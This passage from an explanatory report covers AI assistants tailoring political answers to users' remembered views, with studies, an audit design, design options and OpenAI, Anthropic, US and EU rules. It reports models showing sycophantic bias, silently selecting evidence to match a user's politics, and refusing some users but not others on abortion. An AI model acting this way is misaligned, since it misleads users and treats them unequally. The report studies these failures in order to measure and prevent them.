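Across the 13 models, personal information worsened these results by an average of 45.9 percent for irrelevant personalization, 41.7 percent for preference narrowing and 61.7 percent for sycophantic bias. Wang and colleagues then had five models reason, before answering, about whether the profile and memories were necessary. The table shows two of the five.

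| Model and scale | No personal information | Profile and memory | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, irrelevant personalization | 100 | 96.5 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, preference narrowing | 86.5 | 39.1 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, sycophantic bias | 99.5 | 20.3 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, irrelevant personalization | 99.4 | 21.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, preference narrowing | 71.3 | 22.1 | 36.3 |
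| Gemini 2.5 Pro, sycophantic bias | 55.1 | 0.4 | 21.0 |

Reflection removed most of the needless references to the user but restored only some of the missing options and lost neutrality. A model can stop mentioning that the user owns a shop and still tailor its answer to a shop owner. Dropping the mention may even make silent tailoring worse, because it was the owner's best clue that the answer was tailored.

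The content of the profile mattered, since reversing a preference in it flipped 94.8 percent of the answers. PRISK's questions weren't specifically political, though, so its percentages may not apply to questions about the minimum wage.

### Writing the answer first and restyling it

Another design aims to keep a user's identity from biasing the answer by removing it from the question before the model responds. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this in three stages. First, it removes any identity the user has mentioned, such as "I am a high school student", unless the answer depends on it. Then it answers the neutral question. Finally, it can adapt the answer's presentation to the user and check that the meaning hasn't changed. If the check fails, the user gets the neutral answer.

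The researchers measured how much the quality of answers varied among 18 identities, including religions, age groups and levels of education, by averaging the distance of each identity's score from the overall mean. If a model scored 80 percent for one group and 84 percent for another, the result would be 2 points. The system cut this variation from 0.89 to 0.15 points for Llama 3.3 on a test of common misconceptions, and by an average of 77 percent across all tests and models. Accuracy was as good as when the user mentioned no identity. Instructing models to ignore the user's identity worked less reliably, and on a safety test it increased the variation by 32 percent.

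When researchers only told a model to adapt its style for a high school student or someone with a PhD, the quality of its answers varied more with the user's identity on two of the three tests. Writing the answer before adapting its style allowed a large change in reading level with little change in quality.

All these questions had right answers, and none of the identities was political. A contested question would need a stricter check, because two answers can mean the same thing while one opens with Dube's study and the other mentions it late, where it is easy to miss. The common answer could be an ordered list of considerations, each with a share of the space, and the check could compare order and shares as well as meaning.

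The first stage also takes judgment, because which facts about the user are relevant depends on the question. The owner's shop is relevant if he asks what a higher minimum wage would do to his payroll, but not if he asks whether the state should raise it, since the evidence on that question is the same whether or not he owns a shop.

### Training against changes in content

Companies can also train the model itself to give the same answer to different users. In *consistency training*, a model first answers a plain question. The trainers then add a cue, such as the user's opinion, and train the model to give its original answer anyway. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) found in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that this reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models without harming their general knowledge. The method is attractive for questions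 whose right answer is disputed because it needs no answer key.

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be consistent, describes the rule as a penalty that applies only when the users' hints differ and the answers change. For a style-only assistant, it could be written like this:

penalty = 1 if the question is the same, the users' views differ and the considerations differ; otherwise 0

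Consistency training usually matches answers word for word, so it would discourage changes in style as well as substance. A version that let only style vary would have to compare the content of the answers instead, which is harder to automate.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested four versions of the method on two small models, using hints such as "I believe the answer is B". A further problem was that the trained models ignored correct hints about as much as wrong ones. An assistant loses nothing by ignoring a user's party when it answers political questions, but one that learned to discount whatever users say might also ignore the owner when he correctly points out that his state has already passed a raise.

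The training also worked best when the hint came before the answer options, as it had in the training examples. When the hint came at the end, two of the four versions removed less than a tenth of its effect. Assistants usually receive memories at the start of their input, so training only on memories might not protect against an opinion the stocker adds after her question.

A model can also satisfy a consistency rule by giving everybody an empty answer. Phan and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they trained a model to treat opposing topics alike, such as socialism and capitalism. Rewarding balance alone pushes a model toward hedging and refusing, so they multiplied two scores:

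reward = balance × helpfulness

The score multiplies balance by helpfulness, so an evasive answer earns almost nothing however balanced it is. On the paper's measures, the model's balance rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 percent, both higher than for any of the much larger models tested. The paper compared answers on opposing topics, not answers to users with opposing views, but the same multiplication could work for users.

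### A test for hidden differences

A company or an outside auditor could test whether an assistant adapts only its style by comparing its answers to users who differ only in their politics. The test could use two shelf stockers with the same pay, town and education. The assistant's memory would record left-wing views for one and right-wing views for the other. Comparing a stocker with a shop owner wouldn't work, because a difference between the answers they get might come from their jobs.

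The auditor should vary how users reveal their politics. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates users who give only a label from those who give only an opinion, since a label affects the answer only if the model infers the user's opinions from it. Timoneda uses five levels, from strongly on one side, through undecided, to strongly on the other, which would show whether mild partisans also get different answers.

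The auditor asks each user's question twice, to allow for random variation, and lists the considerations in each answer. These results are invented for illustration:

| Consideration | Left, first answer | Left, second answer | Right, first answer | Right, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay for those who keep their jobs | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fewer people in poverty | yes | yes | no | yes |
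| Lower staff turnover | yes | yes | no | no |
| Possible job losses | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Higher prices | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Strain on small firms' payrolls | no | no | yes | yes |
| Differences in living costs between regions | yes | no | yes | no |
| Fewer first jobs for beginners | no | yes | yes | yes |

The overlap between two answers is the number of considerations they share divided by the number that appear in either. The left-wing user's two answers share five out of seven, or 0.71, and so do the right-wing user's. Of the four pairs that match a left-wing answer with a right-wing one, three have an overlap of 4/8, or 0.50, and one has 5/7, for an average of 0.55. The answers therefore differ more between users than between reruns for the same user, with an average overlap that is 0.16 lower.

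One question isn't enough to tell whether politics has an effect. Four answers can be split into two pairs in three ways, so even if politics had no effect, the split by user would show the highest overlap one time in three. The probability of this happening by chance on all five of five separate questions is 1 in 243.

Overlap doesn't measure how much emphasis each point gets, because a study counts as present whether it gets a paragraph or half a sentence. So the auditor next rewrites every answer in the same plain style, keeping the order and proportions, and has a judge guess each user's politics. With 200 answers, half given to users on each side, a judge guessing at random will be right about 100 times, and between 86 and 114 times in 95 percent of such tests. If the judge is right 120 times, the substance of the answers still differs with the user's politics. If the judge is right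 only 105 times, the auditor should check that the judge can spot deliberately slanted answers, since a poor judge would also do no better than chance.

An assistant that gives everyone the same one-sided answer would pass both parts of this test. To catch this, Timoneda's audit checks whether answers to contested questions fall within a neutral range set in advance, from 4 to 6 on a scale from 0 to 10.

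### Whether style is harmless

Suppose an assistant passes. Its tone might still influence what people believe.

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models descriptions of invented users and compared the answers with ones not tailored to any user. On personal advice, a judge picked the personalized answer as more emotionally validating in 66 percent of comparisons and as more hedged in 70 percent, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

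Personalization affected the models' independence differently depending on their role. As advisers, they challenged users more when they knew something about them, and the personalized answer was more accepting of the user's framing than the unpersonalized one in only 27 percent of comparisons. As debating partners, they became more open to the position of a user who disagreed with them, with the personalized reply the more open one in 73 percent of comparisons. In a ten-round debate, a description of the user didn't make a model abandon its position more often, but rebuttals based on the user's supposed personal experience did.

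A conversation about the minimum wage can easily move from one role to the other. The stocker may ask for an explanation and then object to it, so an auditor who tests only her first question could miss the change.

Kelley and Riedl treat hedging as part of an answer's emotional tone, but on a contested question, hedging also changes how certain a claim sounds. They warn that users may take warmth and validation as agreement, even where a careful reader wouldn't. The stocker could receive the same considerations as the owner and still believe the assistant agreed with her. To detect this, an auditor would have to ask readers what they thought the answer concluded.

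Warmth doesn't necessarily change what people do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes charitable-giving experiments that varied chatbots' emotional language and apparent personality. People's trust and empathy changed, but their donations didn't change consistently.

In studies of personalized persuasion, the chatbot can change its arguments as well as its style. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to chatbots that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Giving the chatbot or its training process information about the person, such as their view and their reasons for it, added 0.43 percentage points to the effect on their opinions. No method of personalization added more than 1 point, while telling the chatbot to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3.

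A smaller experiment seemed to show a much larger benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. Some of these opponents, both human and GPT-4, knew the participant's age, education, politics and other details. The odds that participants moved toward their opponent's view were 81 percent higher against a personalized GPT-4 than against a human who knew nothing about them. But this comparison combines the effects of personalization and of facing GPT-4. The original paper also reported that the personalized GPT-4 significantly outperformed the ordinary one, but the researchers withdrew that claim in a 2026 *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The estimated advantage is 49 percent, with a 95 percent interval from −3 to +128, so it could be large or zero.

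Tailoring a message to the wrong kind of person can backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested personalized donation appeals in two experiments. Correctly personalized messages beat generic ones in only one experiment, while mismatched messages did worse than generic ones in both.

The trust that a friendly style creates is therefore probably a greater concern than arguments matched to the reader, because it could make people less suspicious of slanted evidence. The extra trust does much less damage if everyone gets the same evidence.

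### Arguing in the user's own moral terms

*Moral reframing*, a technique associated with the researchers Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, can look like a mere change of style because the speaker keeps the same position but appeals to the audience's values. For example, a supporter of a higher minimum wage might tell a liberal that it is fair to the lowest paid, and tell a conservative that people who work full time shouldn't need welfare.

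*Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* summarizes earlier experiments in which liberals became more supportive of conservative policies after reading arguments based on liberal values, but not after reading arguments based on conservative values. Conservatives showed the reverse pattern. But *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* argues that some of this evidence is inconclusive about conservatives, and describes a study in which liberals moved toward liberal positions whichever values the argument used. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots told to use moral reframing were less persuasive than chatbots told only to be as persuasive as they could.

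Moral reframing breaks the style-only rule whether or not it persuades, because fairness and self-reliance are different reasons for a raise, and reasons are part of the substance. The drawback of forbidding it is that the shop owner might better understand the case for a raise, and why other people support it, if he heard it in terms of work and self-reliance. An assistant could keep to the rule by giving both users both reasons, or it could offer the reframed version when a user asks for it.

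### Personal examples and short answers

Examples from a user's life, such as the owner's payroll, are another borderline case. One solution is for the assistant to choose the points first and personalize only the numbers. Both users would then read about one worker's pay and one employer's payroll, but the owner would see his own payroll figures.

Adjusting the reading level can change substance too. Dube found "little or no" job loss, and a simplification that shortens this to "no job loss" makes the claim stronger. A style-only system should keep the hedge and simplify the words around it.

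Length is harder to adapt without changing the substance, because a shorter answer has to leave something out. Suppose the common answer has eight considerations at 40 words each, and the stocker prefers 80-word answers, which leaves room for two. If the assistant picks the two that seem most relevant to her, it is selecting evidence again. It could instead rank the considerations once for everybody, alternating between the two sides, and always cut from the bottom. Her politics then wouldn't affect which points she reads. The assistant could also say that it has left some out and offer the rest.

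Differences in answer length can have a political effect. Education is related to party in the United States, so if less educated users get shorter and simpler answers, one party's voters will on average see less of the evidence. A test that compares users with different politics but the same level of education wouldn't detect this. An auditor would also have to compare users with the same politics but different levels of education.

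## Other designs, and the rules companies and governments have set

If an assistant adapts only its style, the company that makes it still has to decide what substance every user gets. Other designs give every user the same text, show several versions, let the user choose one, or have the assistant decline the question. Companies and governments have begun to write rules on the subject, but most cover only some of the ways an assistant could change an answer about the minimum wage.

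### One answer, or several side by side

The simplest design gives everyone the same answer. On a contested question, the assistant ignores the user's name, location and anything it remembers about them, so the stocker and the shop owner get the same studies in the same order if they type the same words. Many users might not mind, since both Democrats and Republicans liked neutral answers best in the research by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. But the design is less helpful to people with particular circumstances, such as the owner, who gets a general account of payrolls and has to do the arithmetic for his own shop. The main danger is that any slant reaches everyone at once.

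OpenAI concedes that one set of AI behaviors will probably never suit everyone, but it also calls a model's defaults powerful. It collected views on those defaults from more than 1,000 people around the world and changed some of its rules as a result. This gives the public some say, although OpenAI's staff reviewed the suggestions before adopting any.

A second design puts several viewpoints in one answer. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues call a model *Overton pluralistic* if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers instead of picking one. (The Overton window is the range of opinions considered acceptable in public debate.) On the minimum wage, the answer would include the arguments for $17, for keeping it at $7.25, and probably for letting each region set its own.

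The evidence for this design is mostly indirect. In a study by Brenner and colleagues, students predicted other people's verdicts with less bias after reading both sides of a lawsuit. One drawback is that the answers are longer. Hall, discussing side-by-side answers in Free Systems, expects some users to find several outputs frustrating and notes that it isn't always obvious which two viewpoints to show.

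Its characteristic failure is false balance. Suppose nine studies of a question point one way and one points the other, and each doubles the odds in favor of the side it supports. A reader who starts at 50 percent and sees all ten should end up 99.6 percent confident in the majority's conclusion, or 256 to 1. If the assistant cites only one study from each side, she stays at 50 percent. Giving both sides equal space does less damage on the minimum wage, where the research is divided, but it would badly mislead someone who asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in 2020. An assistant can reduce the problem by saying how the evidence divides as well as what each side believes.

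### Letting the user pick a side

Hall prefers to let users choose a slant openly. He built a small web app in which a user asks a political question and first gets a neutral answer from Google's Gemini, which follows instructions Hall adapted from those of Claude, OpenAI and Grok. The user can then request another answer from a menu of labelled viewpoints, such as libertarian or MAGA. Each viewpoint is the same model with a different prompt and a recommended reading list.

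He also sketched three ways to put such choices into an ordinary chatbot:

- The assistant answers, then invites the user to read a deeper analysis from a named point of view. This interrupts people least, but they may never accept the invitation.
- The assistant shows answers from different viewpoints next to each other, which is the side-by-side design again.
- The user picks a viewpoint from a marketplace before asking anything. This is the most explicit choice and also the most cumbersome, since most conversations aren't political. People may also forget what they picked.

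The prototype shows that such a menu is easy to build, but not that it helps anyone. Hall lists experiments that companies would need to run, including tests of whether people given an open choice learn more than people given quiet personalization, and how much less they use the product. Chatbots were less persuasive when researchers disclosed the chatbots' aim and instructions, which is some evidence that labels make people more wary.

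But people can also use labels to avoid views, as Republicans did when they passed over CNN stories in Iyengar and Hahn's experiment. The stocker could pick the progressive viewpoint once and never see another, which would leave her in an echo chamber, or at least a bubble, of her own making. Hall's prototype reduces this risk by showing the neutral answer first, but a marketplace where users choose a viewpoint before asking their question doesn't.

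Somebody also has to write the viewpoints, and a company that writes the conservative one badly will offend conservatives and mislead everyone else. Hall suggests asking political groups to help, opening the marketplace to outsiders, or basing each viewpoint on published texts and speeches. A party's approved version may leave out its own supporters' doubts, which would make the first option less useful to a reader who wants to understand the other side.

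### Arguing back

An assistant could use what it knows about a user's opinion to find the best objections to it. Mill wanted learners to face similar objections, and the experiments with chatbots that disagree with users suggest that disagreement can moderate opinions, at least for a while.

How a chatbot disagrees seems to matter. Hruschka and Appel's blunt chatbot did less good than the one that acknowledged other views and asked questions. According to *Designed to Agree*, people who talked to the receptive version were also more willing afterwards to engage with humans who disagreed with them. These participants knew all along that they were talking to an AI, so the design doesn't depend on deceiving anyone.

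An assistant that automatically gives the stocker only the case against a raise and the owner only the case for one is still tailoring its answers. Each user gets a one-sided answer from a source that presents itself as neutral. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that this might bring the two closer together, but their views wouldn't always become more accurate, because a user who is right about a fact would hear mainly reasons to doubt it. Many people also wouldn't enjoy such answers, since participants in several experiments preferred agreeable chatbots.

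Anthropic has decided against making this a default. Fortune (2025) reports that the company has trained Claude to avoid pushing users to "challenge their perspectives" on politics. The objections largely disappear if the stocker asks for counter-arguments, because she then knows what she is getting and can stop when she has had enough.

### Forgetting and refusing

A company could also turn off memory for political questions. This is cruder than filtering out political memories one by one, but users can easily understand it. Judging by the Princeton audit, the average benefit would be small. The assistant would also still see the user's wording and perhaps her name and location.

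The practical difficulty is recognizing political questions. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions are political and a classifier is right 96 percent of the time on both kinds. It will catch 48 of the 50, but it will also switch memory off for 38 of the 950 others. Nearly half of the switch-offs would be mistakes, and someone who asked about her wages for a mortgage application might have to explain her job again. The owner's answer would also no longer take his payroll into account, unless he typed it into the question.

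People often confuse two kinds of refusal. An assistant can decline to discuss the minimum wage, or it can explain the debate but decline to say who is right. The second is compatible with most of the designs here. The first protects the company from accusations of bias, but Hall thinks it is unlikely to last because refusals are unhelpful and unpopular. Refusing to discuss a topic can also be unfair if an assistant refuses some users and answers others, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on abortion in Timoneda's test. McKay notes in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* that OpenAI's February 2025 rules treated such a refusal as itself a kind of agenda.

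### How the designs compare

The entries below are judgments based on the evidence so far, and a good or bad implementation could change many of them.

| Design | Balance | Usefulness | Transparency | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent tailoring | Poor: favors the user's own side | High for personal details, doubtful for contested facts | Poor | Poor: relies on clues about politics |
| Style only | As good as the shared substance | High | Fair: the user can't see how the substance was chosen | Fair: needs preferences but not politics |
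| Same answer for all | As good as that answer | Moderate | Good: anyone can check it | Good |
| Viewpoints side by side | Good, with a risk of false balance | Moderate: long answers | Good | Good |
| Labelled viewpoint | Poor unless the user reads more than one | High for someone who wants a particular case | Good | Fair: the choice itself reveals politics |
| Counter-arguments | Poor within one answer, but may correct the user's own imbalance | High for testing a view, low otherwise | Good only if announced | Poor: must know the user's view |
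| Memory off | As good as the untailored answer | Moderate | Good if the assistant announces it | Fair: the company keeps the memories |
| Refusal to discuss | None | Low | Good if the assistant gives the reason | Good |

A menu is much more open than silent inference, but it can be worse for privacy. Users have to declare their politics, and a company that saves the choice will have a clearer record of their opinions than it could have inferred. The company could avoid this by deleting the choice when the conversation ends.

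Companies can also combine designs. An assistant could give everyone the same substance by default, show more than one viewpoint where the evidence is divided, and argue one side when asked. OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules come fairly close to this.

### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the latest version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. By default, the model should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask it to take a perspective, but it shouldn't infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

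That comes close to a ban on silently tailoring political slant, and OpenAI's ranking of its rules strengthens it. Hints such as a user's history can override the weakest rules, called *guidelines*, but only an explicit instruction can override *user-level* rules. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the objective point of view as a user-level rule in the February 2025 version, and the new default works in the same way. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI also promised that personalization in ChatGPT would never override anything stronger than a guideline (*Model Spec*, 2025). That promise is one of the Spec's "red line" principles, which Mowshowitz found unchanged when he compared the new text with the old (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

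The new version also has a section on using memories and other context. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, the model should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations, but keep what a user said separate from what it inferred. In one example, a user who once asked the model not to let him order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether he means to make an exception, because ordering the cake at once would ignore his earlier request and refusing would apply it too strictly.

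The same reasoning could apply to politics. Suppose the stocker once asked for the union's case because she was writing a leaflet, and now asks a plain question about the minimum wage. The assistant can't be sure from her old request what she wants today, so it could answer objectively or ask her.

Under these rules, ChatGPT may use the owner's payroll when he asks how a $17 minimum wage would affect his shop. It may also write a one-sided case for either user who asks for one. But it shouldn't guess that the stocker is on the left and therefore give her only Dube's study.

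The emphasis of an answer is harder to regulate. Mowshowitz's summary of the context section includes advice to work remembered information in silently or naturally where possible. This makes sense for a recipe, since few people want a notice every time the assistant remembers an allergy. On a contested question, though, the owner may read an answer built around payrolls without learning that the assistant's memory of him shaped it. The rule against inferring a perspective should limit this, but deciding where relevance ends and slant begins takes judgment. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about hard cases.

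Developers who build products on OpenAI's models have more freedom. A union could make an assistant that argues for a higher minimum wage. But in the February 2025 version, OpenAI barred targeted manipulation of political views, which would presumably rule out an assistant that found and exploited each voter's weak spots.

OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The Princeton audit began two days after the new version appeared and found that memory moved ChatGPT's answers slightly toward the user's party. The audit began too soon to show whether the new wording will make a difference, but it suggests that ChatGPT doesn't yet behave entirely as OpenAI wants.

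### What Anthropic's rules allow

Anthropic published its equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026 and uses it in training. On contested political questions, the company wants Claude to give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and keep its opinions to itself unless asked, much as a professional who deals with the public would. Claude should still be willing to make the best case for a view on request. Businesses that build products on Claude can change some of these defaults.

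The constitution has no detailed rule for memories of a user's politics, but its honesty standards apply to many of the same cases. Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter users or create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. If Claude gave the stocker only the studies she would like and let her believe that economists agree, it would violate these standards even if every sentence were accurate. Claude could still use her wage to explain what a raise would mean for her.

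The rule's implications for a milder slant are less clear. If Claude gave the stocker both studies but opened with Dube's because of the stocker's politics, she might not come to believe anything false. The demand for balance would still be a reason not to do this. Like OpenAI, Anthropic acknowledges that its model may fall short of the document.

Anthropic has also put political instructions into Claude's system prompt, the standing text given to the model before each conversation. Fortune reports that the instructions are to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, and to be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which would require Claude, for example, to explain the case against a higher minimum wage so well that people who oppose the increase would recognize the argument as their own.

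### What the companies' bias tests measure

Both companies test their models for political bias, but neither published test gives the model a memory of the user.

Anthropic's test, released in November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of opposite requests on 150 topics. One request might be to explain why the minimum wage should rise, and the other to explain why it shouldn't. A second AI model then compares Claude's two answers and checks whether Claude engaged equally well with both requests, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused either request.

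In the 2025 results that Fortune reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 96, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Companies have since replaced these models, and small differences meant little even then because the score depends on the grader. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, a Claude model and a GPT model graded some pairs of answers differently. The Claude grader gave a pair a lower score when both answers were helpful but one had deeper arguments, better evidence or a clearer structure. The GPT grader seems to have given these differences less weight.

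The test is good at detecting when a model writes a strong essay for one party and a weak one for the other, but it can't detect tailoring. Claude could score a perfect 100 by writing equally good essays for and against a raise when it knows nothing about the user, and still give the stocker and the owner different studies when it remembers them. To detect this, Anthropic would have to vary what Claude remembers about the user as well as the request.

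OpenAI's test, from October 2025, comes a little closer. It asks about 100 topics in five ways each, from a charged liberal wording to a charged conservative one, for a total of about 500 questions, so it measures whether a user's phrasing pulls the model to one side. The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* says the company is mainly concerned with ChatGPT expressing personal opinions, amplifying users' emotional political language and covering only one side. It also objects that OpenAI never defines bias. That is a fair objection to a claim of objectivity, though the listed behaviors are specific enough to test.

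OpenAI also graded a sample of real conversations, some presumably with memory on, and estimated that fewer than 1 in 10,000 ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. But most conversations aren't political, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If 1 percent of answers concerned politics, 1 in 10,000 of all answers would be 1 in 100 political ones. Grading each answer separately also can't show whether ChatGPT tailors its answers to users' views.

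### The American order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office issued guidance on the order for agencies in December 2025. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed* points out that the order covers only what government agencies buy. But companies may well make the same changes in their public products.

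Under the neutrality rule, developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A Labor Department official could therefore ask for the strongest case against a $17 minimum wage and get it. A developer couldn't build opposition to that wage into every answer without making it visible to the user.

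Silent tailoring doesn't fit neatly into either case. The stocker's remembered opinions come from her, so a company might argue that she prompted the slant. But she didn't ask for it, and the judgment is hardly accessible to her if nothing on the screen reveals it. A company could also argue that it encoded nothing intentionally, because the slant is a side effect of training on what raters liked. On that reading, the rule would prohibit deliberately building in a political agenda but not ordinary sycophancy.

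Hall writes in Free Systems that the guidance encourages models to infer what users want and give it to them. But the sentence he quotes permits judgments that users prompt, and doesn't require a company to infer what users want. He argues more convincingly that an explicit menu would satisfy the exception more clearly than quiet personalization would.

None of this protects the stocker at home, because the order doesn't cover her private account, so the company's rules matter more to her there than the government's.

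### European rules on data and recommenders

In the European Union, Article 9 of the GDPR forbids companies to process personal data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception is the user's explicit consent to processing for a specified purpose. Another covers information that a person has clearly made public, which doesn't include an opinion typed into a private chat.

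A stored note that the stocker "supports a higher minimum wage" would very probably count as political data. Her job and her pay are ordinary personal data, which a company can usually store on easier terms. That changes if the assistant uses them to work out her politics. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, that the stricter protection for sensitive data also covers data that reveal something sensitive only indirectly. It is unsettled how far this applies to a language model that infers a user's politics without recording the inference.

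With valid consent, a company could tailor the stocker's answer to her politics. But consent has to be informed, so it would be hard to use it to justify tailoring she doesn't know about. She could let the assistant remember her views for drafting leaflets without agreeing to let it use them to choose evidence for her. The law wouldn't stop an assistant from giving everyone in Europe the same one-sided answer, because that requires no personal data.

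Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. Users in the EU can therefore switch to a feed that isn't based on a profile. The rule applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them.

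Whether this rule covers chatbots depends on whether they count as recommender systems, which the Act defines as systems that suggest information or determine its order or prominence, including in response to a search. Choosing which web pages to show the stocker fits that definition fairly well, but writing two paragraphs about the minimum wage from what a model learned in training fits it much less well. ChatGPT's search feature is large enough to be covered, since OpenAI has reported about 120 million monthly users of it in the EU. If a chatbot's search feature falls under Article 38, the stocker would have a right to search results that her profile hadn't shaped, but she probably couldn't demand the same of the chatbot's written answer.

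Even if Article 38 fully covered AI assistants, they could still legally tailor answers by default without telling users, because it requires only an untailored option that users have to find and switch on. ChatGPT users can already turn memory off, so the option might help them little. It would help more with an assistant that drew on a user's search history or social media activity and offered no simple way to stop.
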